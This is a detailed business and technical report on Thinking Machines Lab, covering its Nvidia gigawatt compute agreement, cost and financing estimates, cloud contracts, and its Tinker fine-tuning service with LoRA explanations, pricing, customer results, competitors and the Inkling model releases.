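The gigawatt is less certain. The companies described a partnership "to deploy at least one gigawatt", but did not publish an order, a price or a penalty for taking less. Deployment "is targeted for early next year", meaning it should begin in early 2027. Thinking Machines Lab gave no date by which the whole gigawatt should be running, so a small first delivery in early 2027 would meet the target.

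News reports made the deal sound firmer than this. Axios wrote that the company "has committed to use" a gigawatt. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026), the companies had revealed that Thinking Machines would buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware. But neither the announcement nor the copy on Nvidia's blog gives a dollar figure. The word "deploy" also doesn't specify who buys the systems. Thinking Machines could buy them or rent them from a cloud company that had bought them. Nvidia makes the sale either way, but Thinking Machines would need tens of billions of dollars at the start only if it bought the systems itself.

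Thinking Machines more likely signed a general agreement, under which it places smaller firm orders as it raises money, than an unconditional order for the full gigawatt. Its known funds in March were the remainder of its $2 billion seed round and Nvidia's new money, and Nvidia would have known that these couldn't pay for the full order. A notice from Thinking Machines' law firm suggests that a contract for the partnership exists, but the terms are not public.

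The companies also agreed on "an effort to design training and serving systems for NVIDIA architectures". A serving system is the software that runs a finished model for its users. Nvidia already offers one, called Dynamo, as SiliconANGLE noted. This part of the agreement sets no measurable goal, but it could matter in the long run, because switching to AMD's chips would cost Thinking Machines more once it had tuned its software closely to Nvidia's chips.

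### What a gigawatt holds and what it costs

Nvidia sells Vera Rubin mainly in racks, cabinets that each hold 72 Rubin graphics chips (GPUs) and 36 Vera processors. The Japanese company Noetra is building a 140-megawatt data centre with 382 of these racks, containing about 27,500 GPUs, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. At the same number of racks per megawatt, one gigawatt would power about 2,700 racks containing 196,000 GPUs.

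Other figures from Nvidia imply many more GPUs per gigawatt. In August, Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told analysts that a 4.25-gigawatt campus could hold about 1.5 million GPUs (*Q2 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026), or about 353,000 GPUs in 4,900 racks per gigawatt. The Japanese plan works out to 366 kilowatts per rack and the campus to only 204, perhaps because the Japanese total includes more cooling, storage and spare capacity. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin therefore means roughly 200,000 to 350,000 GPUs.

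The cost is usually estimated at $50 billion. *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal*, a Reuters story from the day of the announcement, attributed that figure to industry executives. SiliconANGLE cited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who gave the same figure in 2025, with GPUs making up about two thirds of it.

That estimate is probably too low for Vera Rubin. Kress told analysts that Nvidia's revenue opportunity per gigawatt had grown from roughly $18 billion with Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. The $40 billion figure is for a customer who buys nearly everything Nvidia offers for a data centre, including networking and a new type of chip for answering users quickly, and a customer could buy less. But if Nvidia's equipment costs $40 billion, a $50 billion total leaves only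 $10 billion for land, buildings, power, cooling and all other equipment.

Huang's estimate left about $17 billion for everything except GPUs. Adding Nvidia's $40 billion gives a total of $57 billion, about 70% of which would go to Nvidia. The total may be slightly too high, because some of the $17 billion probably already went to Nvidia for networking, but it is within the $50 billion to $60 billion range used by the forecasting firm FutureSearch.

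### What a year's rent would be

The annual rent for a gigawatt can be estimated from what the hardware costs its owner. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts that cost at $3.57 per GPU per hour, including the purchase price, the data centre and electricity. This comes to about $31,300 per GPU per year. A gigawatt with 196,000 GPUs would cost its owner about $6.1 billion a year, and one with 353,000 GPUs about $11 billion.

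The higher figure fits better with Nvidia's prices. If an owner spreads $40 billion of equipment over five years, that alone costs $8 billion a year, before buildings, electricity or interest. A recent contract also supports the higher figure. Anthropic agreed to pay the cloud company Lambda $35 billion to use a data centre of roughly 350 megawatts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026), which summarised Reuters reporting. That is $100 billion per gigawatt over the life of the contract, or $10 billion a year if it runs for ten years and $20 billion if it runs for five. A cloud company also wants a profit, so $11 billion is a reasonable minimum for a year's rent.

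| Cost of one gigawatt of Vera Rubin | Amount | Part covered by a $5 billion round | Part covered by Nvidia's $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building it, usual press estimate | $50 billion | 10% | 5% |
| Building it, with Nvidia's August figure | $57 billion | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Nvidia's equipment alone | $40 billion | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| One year's rent at the owner's cost, fewer GPUs | $6.1 billion | 81% | 41% |
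| One year's rent at the owner's cost, more GPUs | $11 billion | 45% | 23% |

So the whole round would pay to build less than a tenth of the gigawatt, or to rent all of it for five or six months. Nvidia's own contribution would cover less than three months of rent.

### Following the money from Nvidia and back

If the round closes at $5 billion and Nvidia supplies half, as the September reports said, Thinking Machines would spend about $3.5 billion on computing. This estimate relies on Kress's statement to analysts that roughly 70% of venture funding in AI goes on computing. If the company built its own data centre at $57 billion a gigawatt, the $3.5 billion would buy about 61 megawatts, or 6% of the planned gigawatt. About $2.5 billion of that spending would go to Nvidia.

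Nvidia would therefore get back in sales about as much as it invested. Other investors would supply half of the money for those sales, so only about half of Nvidia's own $2.5 billion would return to it. Critics call this circular financing. At its latest quarter's net profit margin of about 56%, Nvidia would earn about $1.4 billion on the sales, reducing the net cost of its roughly 5.6% stake in Thinking Machines to about $1.1 billion.

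That calculation credits the investment with sales that Nvidia could probably have made to somebody else, so it makes the investment look like more of a bargain than it probably is. Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of Nvidia's business in the next fiscal year, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70%. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. As long as supply limits Nvidia's sales, the extra profit from the investment is much smaller than $1.4 billion.

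Nvidia's $2.5 billion would cover about 6% of the equipment cost for the full gigawatt, so the idea that Nvidia is paying for its own order is even less accurate at that scale. Thinking Machines would have to find the other 94% elsewhere, along with $17 billion for the rest of the data centre.

### If a cloud company owns the hardware

Renting changes the result because a tenant pays over several years, while Nvidia collects payment when it sells the hardware. At $11 billion a year for a gigawatt, the same $3.5 billion would pay one year's rent on about 320 megawatts, five times as much as Thinking Machines could build with that money. The cloud company would first have to spend about $18 billion on the site, including nearly $13 billion to Nvidia.

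| | Thinking Machines builds | Thinking Machines rents for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Its spending on computing | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Capacity it gets | About 61 megawatts | About 320 megawatts |
| Nvidia's sales | About $2.5 billion | About $12.7 billion |
| Money others must supply | None | About $18 billion at the start |
| After the first year | It owns the hardware | It owes another $3.5 billion a year to stay |

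An investment of $2.5 billion could thus help bring about sales five times its size, provided that somebody else takes the risk that Thinking Machines runs out of money. Renting the full gigawatt for five years would cost at least $55 billion, about as much as building it. The rent of $11 billion a year is roughly 37 times the company's annualised revenue of $300 million, so it could not pay that from anything like its present sales.

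A young tenant becomes a problem because the cloud company would borrow most of the money. According to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan*, such a project needs capital, a data centre and an offtake contract, which is a customer's promise to pay for the computing. Each is hard to get without the others. Lenders want either the customer's contract or a guarantee from a hyperscaler with a high credit rating. Customers want proof that the cloud company can pay deposits on the equipment, and data-centre owners want a solid customer and lenders in place.

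Lenders would probably not finance a whole gigawatt on the basis of a contract with Thinking Machines alone. A hyperscaler such as Google could own the hardware and finance it from its own funds, or Nvidia could guarantee part of the payments, as it already does for some cloud companies. Kress explained the arrangement in August. Nvidia reassures the lenders by promising to pay for a portion of a site's capacity whether or not anybody uses it, and in return it receives part of the revenue above the guaranteed minimum. "In this model, we get paid twice," she said, once for the hardware and again from the rent.

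Nobody has reported such a guarantee for Thinking Machines. If Nvidia gave one, it could easily be larger than the investment. A promise covering half of the rent on a gigawatt for five years would expose Nvidia to as much as $27.5 billion, eleven times the $2.5 billion it would pay for shares. Nvidia could reduce any loss by finding another tenant, which would be easy in a shortage but much harder in a glut. A full account of how far Nvidia is financing this customer would therefore include guarantees as well as share purchases.

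### The computing the company already uses

Thinking Machines already rents a good deal of computing. Its largest known contract is with Google, whose cloud division it has used since 2025. On 22 April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced an expanded agreement under which Thinking Machines would be among the first Google customers to use GB300 NVL72 racks, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In early tests, training and serving ran twice as fast on these racks as on the previous generation of GPUs.

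Google also emphasised its network, which matters for reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. The machines that update the model's weights must keep sending them to the machines that make the attempts, and a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. Tinker runs on the same infrastructure, and Nvidia wrote that Thinking Machines was scaling Tinker on the new racks.

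Google gave no price. TechCrunch's source valued the deal in the "single-digit billions", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026). FutureSearch estimates that this would pay for the equivalent of 50 to 200 megawatts. Payments under the contract would also draw on the proceeds of the new round, leaving less for the gigawatt. A $4 billion contract over four years, for example, would take $1 billion a year. Like Nvidia, Google has ties to Thinking Machines as both supplier and investor, because its parent company, Alphabet, owns GV, one of the seed investors.

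The evidence for a second purchase is weak. FutureSearch lists an order for 5,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, placed in May 2026 for $471.7 million, but its source is an investment newsletter on Substack, and no company is known to have confirmed the order. The price comes to about $94,000 a chip, or $47 billion a gigawatt using FutureSearch's estimate of the power involved. That is close to the cost per gigawatt of a complete data centre, so if the order is real, the sum may well include networking and hosting or several years of rent.

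Thinking Machines also has a smaller, much better documented contract with the data-centre company Crusoe. In September 2026 Crusoe announced that Thinking Machines would pay $65 million a year for managed inference, in which Crusoe runs the models on its own machines and guarantees a level of service. ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026) reports that the service covers Thinking Machines' Inkling models, versions it has fine-tuned, and the open-weight GLM 5.2 and 5.3. The models run on dedicated Nvidia B200 systems. The two companies are also considering using the service to generate synthetic training data.

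Most of those chips will be in Crusoe's one-megawatt Spark data centres, according to 金融界's *Crusoe与Thinking Machines签6500万美元年度算力合同* (2026). The Chinese wording could mean one site or several, but several seems more likely. For a single megawatt, $65 million a year would be about six times the minimum rent estimated above for Vera Rubin, even allowing for the software and engineers that Crusoe supplies.

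| Agreement | Hardware | Reported value | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, March 2026 | At least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin | Not public | Mostly training |
| Google Cloud, April 2026 | GB300 racks | Single-digit billions of dollars | Training, reinforcement learning, Tinker |
| Unconfirmed order, May 2026 | 5,000 B300 chips | $471.7 million | Not known |
| Crusoe, September 2026 | B200 systems | $65 million a year | Running models for users |

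All of these agreements involve Nvidia chips. AMD is also a shareholder but has no known contract to supply Thinking Machines. Nvidia therefore already benefits when Thinking Machines spends more on computing, whether or not the gigawatt of capacity is built.

### The missing site and the first deliveries

No site, hosting company or power contract for the gigawatt was publicly known when FutureSearch made its forecast, and none is known to have emerged since. The companies may have chosen a site privately, but the lack of an announcement makes a large deployment in early 2027 unlikely. Huang told analysts in August that securing land, power and a building often takes two or three years. A data centre started from scratch in March 2026 would be ready in 2028 or 2029, so the first systems will almost certainly have to go into one that somebody else has already built or nearly finished.

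FutureSearch's median forecast is that Thinking Machines will have about 0.74 gigawatts of computing in operation or contracted to be live by the end of 2028, with a 10% chance of less than 0.18 gigawatts and a 10% chance of more than 1.83. These totals include 0.1 to 0.2 gigawatts from Google and other clouds. The upper range is high partly because the forecast's rules might count the whole March agreement regardless of when the systems arrive. The median looks high, since subtracting the cloud capacity leaves 0.54 to 0.64 gigawatts of Vera Rubin, which would cost $31 billion to $36 billion to build. Thinking Machines has a prospective $5 billion round and no known site, so it seems more likely to have less than half a gigawatt actually in operation by then.

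The hardware is now less of an obstacle. In July, Vera Rubin was still at an early stage. Ibarra and colleagues analysed tests by the cloud company CoreWeave on a pre-production rack, and found that it produced about two to four times the output per megawatt of GB300 at most of the speeds they compared. They had not verified CoreWeave's measurements. They expected Nvidia to increase production faster than it had with Blackwell, because the new racks have a simpler design without internal cables and Nvidia had already worked through problems with Blackwell's copper connections. Rubin chips can also run low-level software written for Blackwell, which makes the new systems easier to get working.

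Kress said that production shipments began in August and that Nvidia already had orders from every major hyperscaler and AI cloud. She expected Vera Rubin to bring in about 20% of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for that quarter was $107.6 billion, so a 20% share would be about $21.5 billion. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that is enough for a little over half a gigawatt. The Thinking Machines order would take roughly two quarters of production at that rate, and much less as output grows.

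Other buyers want the same systems, however. Amazon's cloud business alone is adding two million Nvidia GPUs between autumn 2026 and mid-2028, though not all of them will be Rubin chips. The March agreement may have given Thinking Machines a valuable place in the queue, although the companies have not published any delivery guarantee.

Waiting could also cost money. Memory has become much more expensive, and Kress said that Nvidia's price increases would take effect in the first quarter of its next fiscal year, February to April 2027. Thinking Machines hopes to start deployment around then. Unless the March agreement fixed the price, the gigawatt may cost more than these estimates suggest.

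## Tinker, the fine-tuning service that Thinking Machines sells

Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further on a user's own data or tasks. It works with open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download, run and alter the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds.

A large model doesn't fit on a single GPU, and spreading its training across many GPUs takes specialised engineers. Tinker's customers don't need those engineers. They write the training loop, a short Python program, and run it on an ordinary computer without a GPU. Tinker does the heavy calculation on many GPUs and handles any that fail. The customer still chooses the data, the measure of success and the order of the steps. Customers can switch to another model by changing one string in the program, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*,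 the introduction to the service's documentation.

The program mostly uses four commands. `sample` generates text with the model. `forward_backward` compares the model's predictions with what the customer wants and calculates how each trainable weight should change. `optim_step` then changes the weights, and `save_state` stores a checkpoint from which training can resume.

### Training on examples

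In supervised fine-tuning, the customer provides inputs with the right outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training and Sampling*, a beginner's guide, demonstrates this with Pig Latin, a word game in which "banana split" becomes "anana-bay plit-say". The guide's program contains seven such pairs.

The program first cuts each pair into tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. It marks the tokens of the translation with a 1 and everything before them with a 0, so that the model learns to write translations and not to repeat the question. Then it sends the pairs to Tinker with `forward_backward`. Each translation token adds −ln p to the loss, the total penalty, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token given a 50% probability adds 0.69, and one given 90% adds 0.11. Tinker calculates how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the loss, and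 `optim_step` adjusts the weights to reduce it. The program repeats both commands six times on the same seven pairs.

At the end, `sample` produces eight translations of "coffee break". The guide prints three typical ones, including "offe-bay eak-bay", and all three are wrong. Thinking Machines offers the exercise only to demonstrate the commands, and seven examples are far too few for real use. The examples are also inconsistent, because one moves the first letter of "split" to the end to make "plit-say", while another moves the first two letters of "space" to make "ace-spay". Tinker trains on whatever the customer sends, so customers have to find mistakes like this themselves.

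### Training on scores

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where an answer is easier to check than to write out in advance. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 04*, the program trains Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school maths problems. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a snapshot of the current weights and uses `sample` to get eight answers to each of 16 problems, 128 answers in all.
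2. On the customer's own computer, it scores each answer 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. It subtracts the average score of the eight answers to the same problem. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. It sends the answers and these values to `forward_backward`, and `optim_step` makes the answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely.

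If the eight answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every value in the third step is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happened with half to three quarters of the problems at each step of the run that Thinking Machines published. The run lasted only ten steps, and the number of right answers out of 128 went from nine at the first step to ten at the last. This is no real evidence of learning, especially as each step used different problems. Serious runs are much longer, and a customer would call `save_state` periodically to avoid losing work.

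According to *TrainingClient*, Thinking Machines Lab's technical reference for these commands, customers can also write their own loss function instead of using one that Tinker supplies. This helps researchers, who often want to test a training method that no standard service offers.

### How LoRA works

Tinker leaves the original weights of a model unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces each such matrix W with

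W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are much thinner matrices than W, and training changes only them. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the addition. If α is 32, a common choice, and r is also 32, the scaling factor α/r is 1 and the formula becomes W′ = W + BA.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million values. At rank 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so each has 131,072 values, for a total of 262,144. LoRA therefore trains about 1.6% as many values as full fine-tuning, which would change all of W. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero at first and the model behaves exactly as it did before. BA can only represent fairly simple changes, because each of its 4,096 columns is a mixture of the same 32 columns of B.

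LoRA also reduces the amount of calculation. Full fine-tuning does three large multiplications for each matrix: one to produce the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers and one to work out how W should change. LoRA skips the third and adds some small multiplications for B and A. For the matrix above, LoRA does 68% as much calculation as full fine-tuning.

### Why customers can share one model

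The saving in memory is much larger than the saving in calculation. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each customer needs a separate copy of the model. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so copies for a hundred customers would take up 1.6 terabytes. A rank-32 addition to the same model, called an adapter, takes up about 175 megabytes. One copy of the model and a hundred adapters fit in less than 34 gigabytes.

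Tinker uses this to train several customers' models at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* describes how Tinker assigns each job to a pool of machines that work in lock-step. In each cycle, the pool can do the calculations for several adapters, often from different customers. While one customer's program scores answers, the GPUs run another customer's job, so they can stay busy even when each customer sends only a little data at a time.

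Customers pay only for the computing they use, but sharing can make them wait. A small batch of data takes as long as a large one, because both occupy a full cycle. A program that waits for the result of `forward_backward` before it requests `optim_step` misses the next cycle, so it needs three cycles for a step that could take one.

Sharing reduces the number of chips Tinker needs, so Tinker alone would have to grow enormously to use the gigawatt of computing capacity planned with Nvidia. Most of that capacity is presumably meant for training the company's own models.

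### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Tinker offers only LoRA, so its usefulness depends on how much customers lose by not changing all the weights. The company's main evidence on this is *LoRA Without Regret*, which its chief scientist, John Schulman, and colleagues published in September 2025, just before Tinker's launch. They used LoRA to train Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared the results with full fine-tuning. For each setting they tried a range of learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, so that a badly chosen rate wouldn't put either method at a disadvantage.

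On supervised tasks with small to medium-sized datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final quality. It learned more slowly once the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, which happened sooner at low ranks. It also did worse in some tests when each step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank didn't help. Many earlier users had applied LoRA only to a model's attention layers, which relate the words in a text to each other, but the researchers got much better results when they also applied it to the other layers, which hold most of the weights.

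In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The researchers attribute this to how little information the model gets from the scores. A score of right or wrong gives it at most one bit per answer, however long the answer is. One of their experiments used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each, so the scores provided at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trainable values, which is more than enough to store that information.

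Thinking Machines stood to gain from this result because it was about to sell a LoRA service. But it published the method in enough detail for others to check, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing the experiments with free software. It is less clear how far the results extend. The reinforcement-learning experiments used only maths problems with answers that a program can check, and the largest model named in the detailed comparisons has 30 billion parameters, while Tinker's largest now has 2.8 trillion. The researchers also accept that LoRA does worse when training uses huge amounts of text, as a model's original training does. Tinker suits a customer who wants a model to show good judgement on a narrow task, but full fine-tuning may be better for one who wants it to absorb a vast new body of knowledge.

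### From private beta to production

Thinking Machines launched Tinker as a private beta on 1 October 2025, with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. It was free at first, and charges for use were due to start within weeks, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. Early users included teams at Princeton and Stanford.

On 12 December 2025 the company opened the service to everyone, ending the waiting list. The release, announced in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, added image input and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. It also let other software use a customer's model, even during training, through the same kind of interface as OpenAI's models.

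Tinker's first users were AI researchers who knew how to train models but didn't want to manage GPUs. By the service's first anniversary, demand from large companies had shifted the company's work towards speed, security and running finished models, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). The company had added more than 20 models, the ability to train on audio, and controls that corporate buyers expect, such as single sign-on and audit logs. It had also moved the whole service to newer GPUs twice without interrupting anyone's training. It promises never to train on customers' data.

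Thinking Machines recently added its own optimizer, Dimuon, to Tinker. An optimizer is the rule that turns the output of `forward_backward` into changes to the weights, and Tinker's standard one is the widely used AdamW. In the company's supervised tests, Dimuon reached a lower loss than AdamW in fewer steps, and each step took about as long. Since Tinker charges by the token, a customer who needs fewer steps also pays less. Dimuon was no better than AdamW in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *What's new* recommends it for jobs with a lot of supervised training. Customers have to choose the optimizer at the start of a run, and Dimuon needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times higher than AdamW's.

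The other addition, StableReinforce, addresses a common cause of failure in reinforcement learning. The model that generates the answers often differs slightly from the model in training. It may be a few updates behind, because customers save time by generating new answers while training continues on old ones. Even when the weights are identical, rounding differences can give the two models slightly different probabilities. If the gap grows, the updates no longer suit the model in training, and the run can collapse. StableReinforce records extra information when the model generates an answer and uses it to keep training stable. It worked in the company's own tests, but it is an early version that may change.

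Production inference, or running a finished model for real users, is the least developed part of the service. Tinker has always let customers generate text from their models, but mainly for testing and training. A separate production service is in beta with a waiting list and supports only the company's own Inkling models. Thinking Machines already buys capacity for production inference from Crusoe.

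### What it costs

Tinker charges separately for reading input, generating output and training, with different prices for each model. The main prices in Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* are these, per million tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Reading input | Generating | Training | One pass over 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.195 | $0.60 | $0.44 | $44 |
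| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | $0.33 | $0.84 | $0.737 | $74 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | $0.30 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $150 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $0.70 | $5.60 | $4.10 | $410 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 17 billion | $1.65 | $7.50 | $6.60 | $660 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | $3.78 | $12.15 | $14.58 | $1,458 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $6.00 | $25.00 | $32.00 | $3,200 |

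Training Inkling 2 Small costs $1.50 per million tokens. One pass over 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million English words, therefore costs $150, and three passes cost $450. The price doubles for training on texts longer than 64,000 tokens.

Most of the large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. That is why Inkling 2 Small costs much less to train than Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that uses all its parameters for every token. Qwen3.5-397B costs more than four times as much to train as Inkling 2 Small, even though both use 17 billion parameters per token. Thinking Machines may have made its own model unusually efficient, or it may be accepting a lower margin to attract users. Nvidia's Nemotron models have a temporary 50% discount, and it isn't public whether Nvidia or Thinking Machines is paying for it.

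Reinforcement learning costs more than the training price alone, because customers pay to generate each answer as well as to train on it. Suppose a run on Inkling 2 Small has 100 steps, each with 128 answers of 2,000 tokens to problems of 500 tokens. Generating the answers costs $25.60, training on the problems and answers costs $48, and reading the problems costs less than $2, for a total of about $75. Models that reason at length before answering can easily write ten times as much, which would bring the total to about $650.

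Failed experiments add to the cost of fine-tuning. In a demonstration reported by 智东西, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by itself in 4 hours and 17 minutes. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its own errors. The fine-tuned model's error on unseen data was about 15% lower than the original's, and the job cost $426. That would buy 578 million training tokens at Tinker's price for Qwen3.5-4B, so much of the money probably went on Inkling's own work and discarded attempts.

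Even so, these are small sums for a company valued at $40 billion. Annualised revenue of $300 million would take two million $150 passes a year. Tinker must therefore depend heavily on customers who use the most expensive models, run reinforcement learning at large scale or experiment constantly.

*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that the company raised some Tinker prices by 10% in July 2026, when training Qwen3-8B went from $0.40 to its present $0.44. In October the company said it was passing on efficiency gains as price cuts. Huynh estimates that Tinker is good value for occasional experiments and for large mixture-of-experts models, but costs two to four times as much as renting GPUs directly to train a small model. His article appeared on the site of Beam, a cloud company that wants those customers, but the estimate is plausible because a small model fits on one or two GPUs,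 which leaves Tinker with far less difficult engineering to do for the customer.

### Who uses it and what they get

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the product page, names more than a dozen customers and research groups. Several of them report how a trained model compared with its starting point or with a larger model:

| Customer | Model it trained | Task | Before training | After training | Larger model |
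|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater, an investment firm | Qwen3-235B | Picking out useful financial information | Not given | 84.7% | GPT-5.5: 78.2% |
| Exa, a search company | Qwen3-4B | Questions that need several sources | 50.0% | 83.9% | Qwen3-235B: 77.4% |
| Architect Labs | Kimi K2.5 | Writing code for chip designs | 48.4% | 54.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 54.5% |
| Mercor, which builds training tasks for AI labs | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Banking, law and consulting tasks | 11.5% | 22.9% | Not given |

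Cost is often the stronger reason to train a model. Bridgewater's model makes about 30% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and costs a fourteenth as much to run. The database company Chroma trained a small OpenAI model to search documents. The model finds the right evidence slightly less well than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but costs about a third of a cent per query instead of six cents. Glean, which sells internal search to companies, reports that its trained model helped cut response time by about half and the number of tokens by a quarter, with answers of similar quality.

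Some users do research with Tinker. Axiom Math used it to train a system that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for students, eight within the time allowed. A group at MIT used it to develop a training method that reduces forgetting, a frequent side effect of fine-tuning. Ordinary supervised training on the use of software tools lowered a small model's average score on six other tests from 65.5% to 56.0%. With the new method, the score was 65.4%, and the model also learned to use the tools better.

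Thinking Machines chose these cases, and many of the figures come from the customers, so the results show what is possible rather than what a typical customer gets. A test that resembles the training data also favours the trained model. Bridgewater needs a model for only six tasks, far fewer than a general model like GPT-5.5 has to handle.

The advantage may not last, either. Chroma compared its model with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 by the time Bridgewater did its tests. Each new general model reduces the specialised models' lead, and some customers will find that they no longer need theirs. Others will train again on a better open-weight model, which brings Tinker more business. The forecasting company Mantic has used Tinker since its launch, and Matthew Aitchison, an engineer there, reports that experiments that used to take weeks can now give results within a day.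 A company that keeps running experiments pays month after month, unlike one that trains a single model and stops.

### Rivals, and how easily customers can leave

Customers can download any checkpoint they have saved. Tinker also exports trained weights in the format used by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, so customers can train a model on Tinker and run it elsewhere.

The training programs are portable too. The cloud company Baseten sells a service, Loops, that uses the same command names, from `forward_backward` to `save_state`, and also offers downloads. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes a training server compatible with Tinker's commands. The open-source TuFT lets users fine-tune on their own shared machines with Tinker's client software. The example code in Twinkle's *Tinker Client* uses the usual Tinker commands with the address of a different server.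 Moving a real project would take more testing, but the customer wouldn't need to rewrite the training loop.

In the month after Tinker's launch, Thinking Machines Lab published a call for community projects, *Tinker* (2025), which invited outsiders to build "a clean self-hosted implementation" of its training interface. A shared interface makes Tinker less risky to adopt, because customers who dislike the prices can leave. It may also bring in users who learned the commands elsewhere. But it lets competitors sell to people who learned the commands from Thinking Machines, and it makes high prices hard to sustain.

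Large companies can also build such a service themselves. Salesforce AI Research's *AutoInfra* describes one that the company's researchers built, inspired by Tinker. It keeps Tinker's commands but runs the training on Salesforce's own pool of GPUs. Salesforce runs many experiments in parallel, which makes it the kind of customer Thinking Machines now wants, but such customers can also most easily afford an in-house alternative.

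Users with small models can fine-tune them with free software on rented machines or their own. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with the trainer and the answer-generating models on separate rented machines. The machines exchange only a rank-1 adapter of a few megabytes, so they don't need the expensive fast network that usually connects GPUs. Users of Thinking Machines' own models don't have to use Tinker either. According to Unsloth's *Fine-tuning Inkling 2 Mini Guide*, Inkling 2 Mini can be fine-tuned with free tools on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. Inkling 2 Small is also available on other platforms.

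With OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer submits a job with a way of grading the answers, and OpenAI runs the training loop on its own closed models. Customers have less control than with Tinker and can't download the weights. OpenAI charges for training time rather than tokens, according to its *Billing guide for the reinforcement fine tuning API*, so harder problems cost more because they take the model longer.

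Tinker is probably most likely to keep customers who train very large models. Few companies can train a trillion-parameter model on their own, and sharing makes it affordable for those who need to do so only occasionally. Dimuon and StableReinforce could also help Tinker keep customers, if they come to depend on them before rivals offer something similar. Corporate security reviews take time, so a company that has completed one for Tinker won't be eager to start another.

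Model retirements could help or hurt Tinker. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, and Tinker removed 19 models on 12 June 2026, including every Llama model and Kimi K2 Thinking, which it had added six months earlier. The retired models also include the ones that Exa and Architect Labs fine-tuned. Customers with adapters for these models have to run them somewhere else or train again on a newer model. Some will retrain on Tinker, but having to redo the work also gives customers a good opportunity to compare prices.

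Running finished models would give Thinking Machines steadier revenue than training them. A customer whose version of Inkling 2 Small generates ten billion tokens a month would pay $10,000 a month at the beta price, compared with $150 for a training pass over 100 million tokens. Customers who fine-tune a Qwen or Kimi model can't currently use the production service to run it. They have good reason to download the weights and pay another company to run them, and that company then receives the larger payment.

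## The Inkling models and the 2026 coding updates

Thinking Machines can earn those larger payments only from customers who build on its own models, and it had none until July 2026. On 15 July it released Inkling, which it had trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The launch post, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), describes the model as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The company presented it as a good starting point for fine-tuning and put it on Tinker the same day. It released three more models by the end of November.

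| Model | Release in 2026 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% | Apache 2.0 |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion | 12 billion | 4.3% | Apache 2.0 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 594 billion | 17 billion | 2.9% | Closed at launch, Apache 2.0 planned for the following week |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion | 3.4 billion | 12.9% | Open weights |

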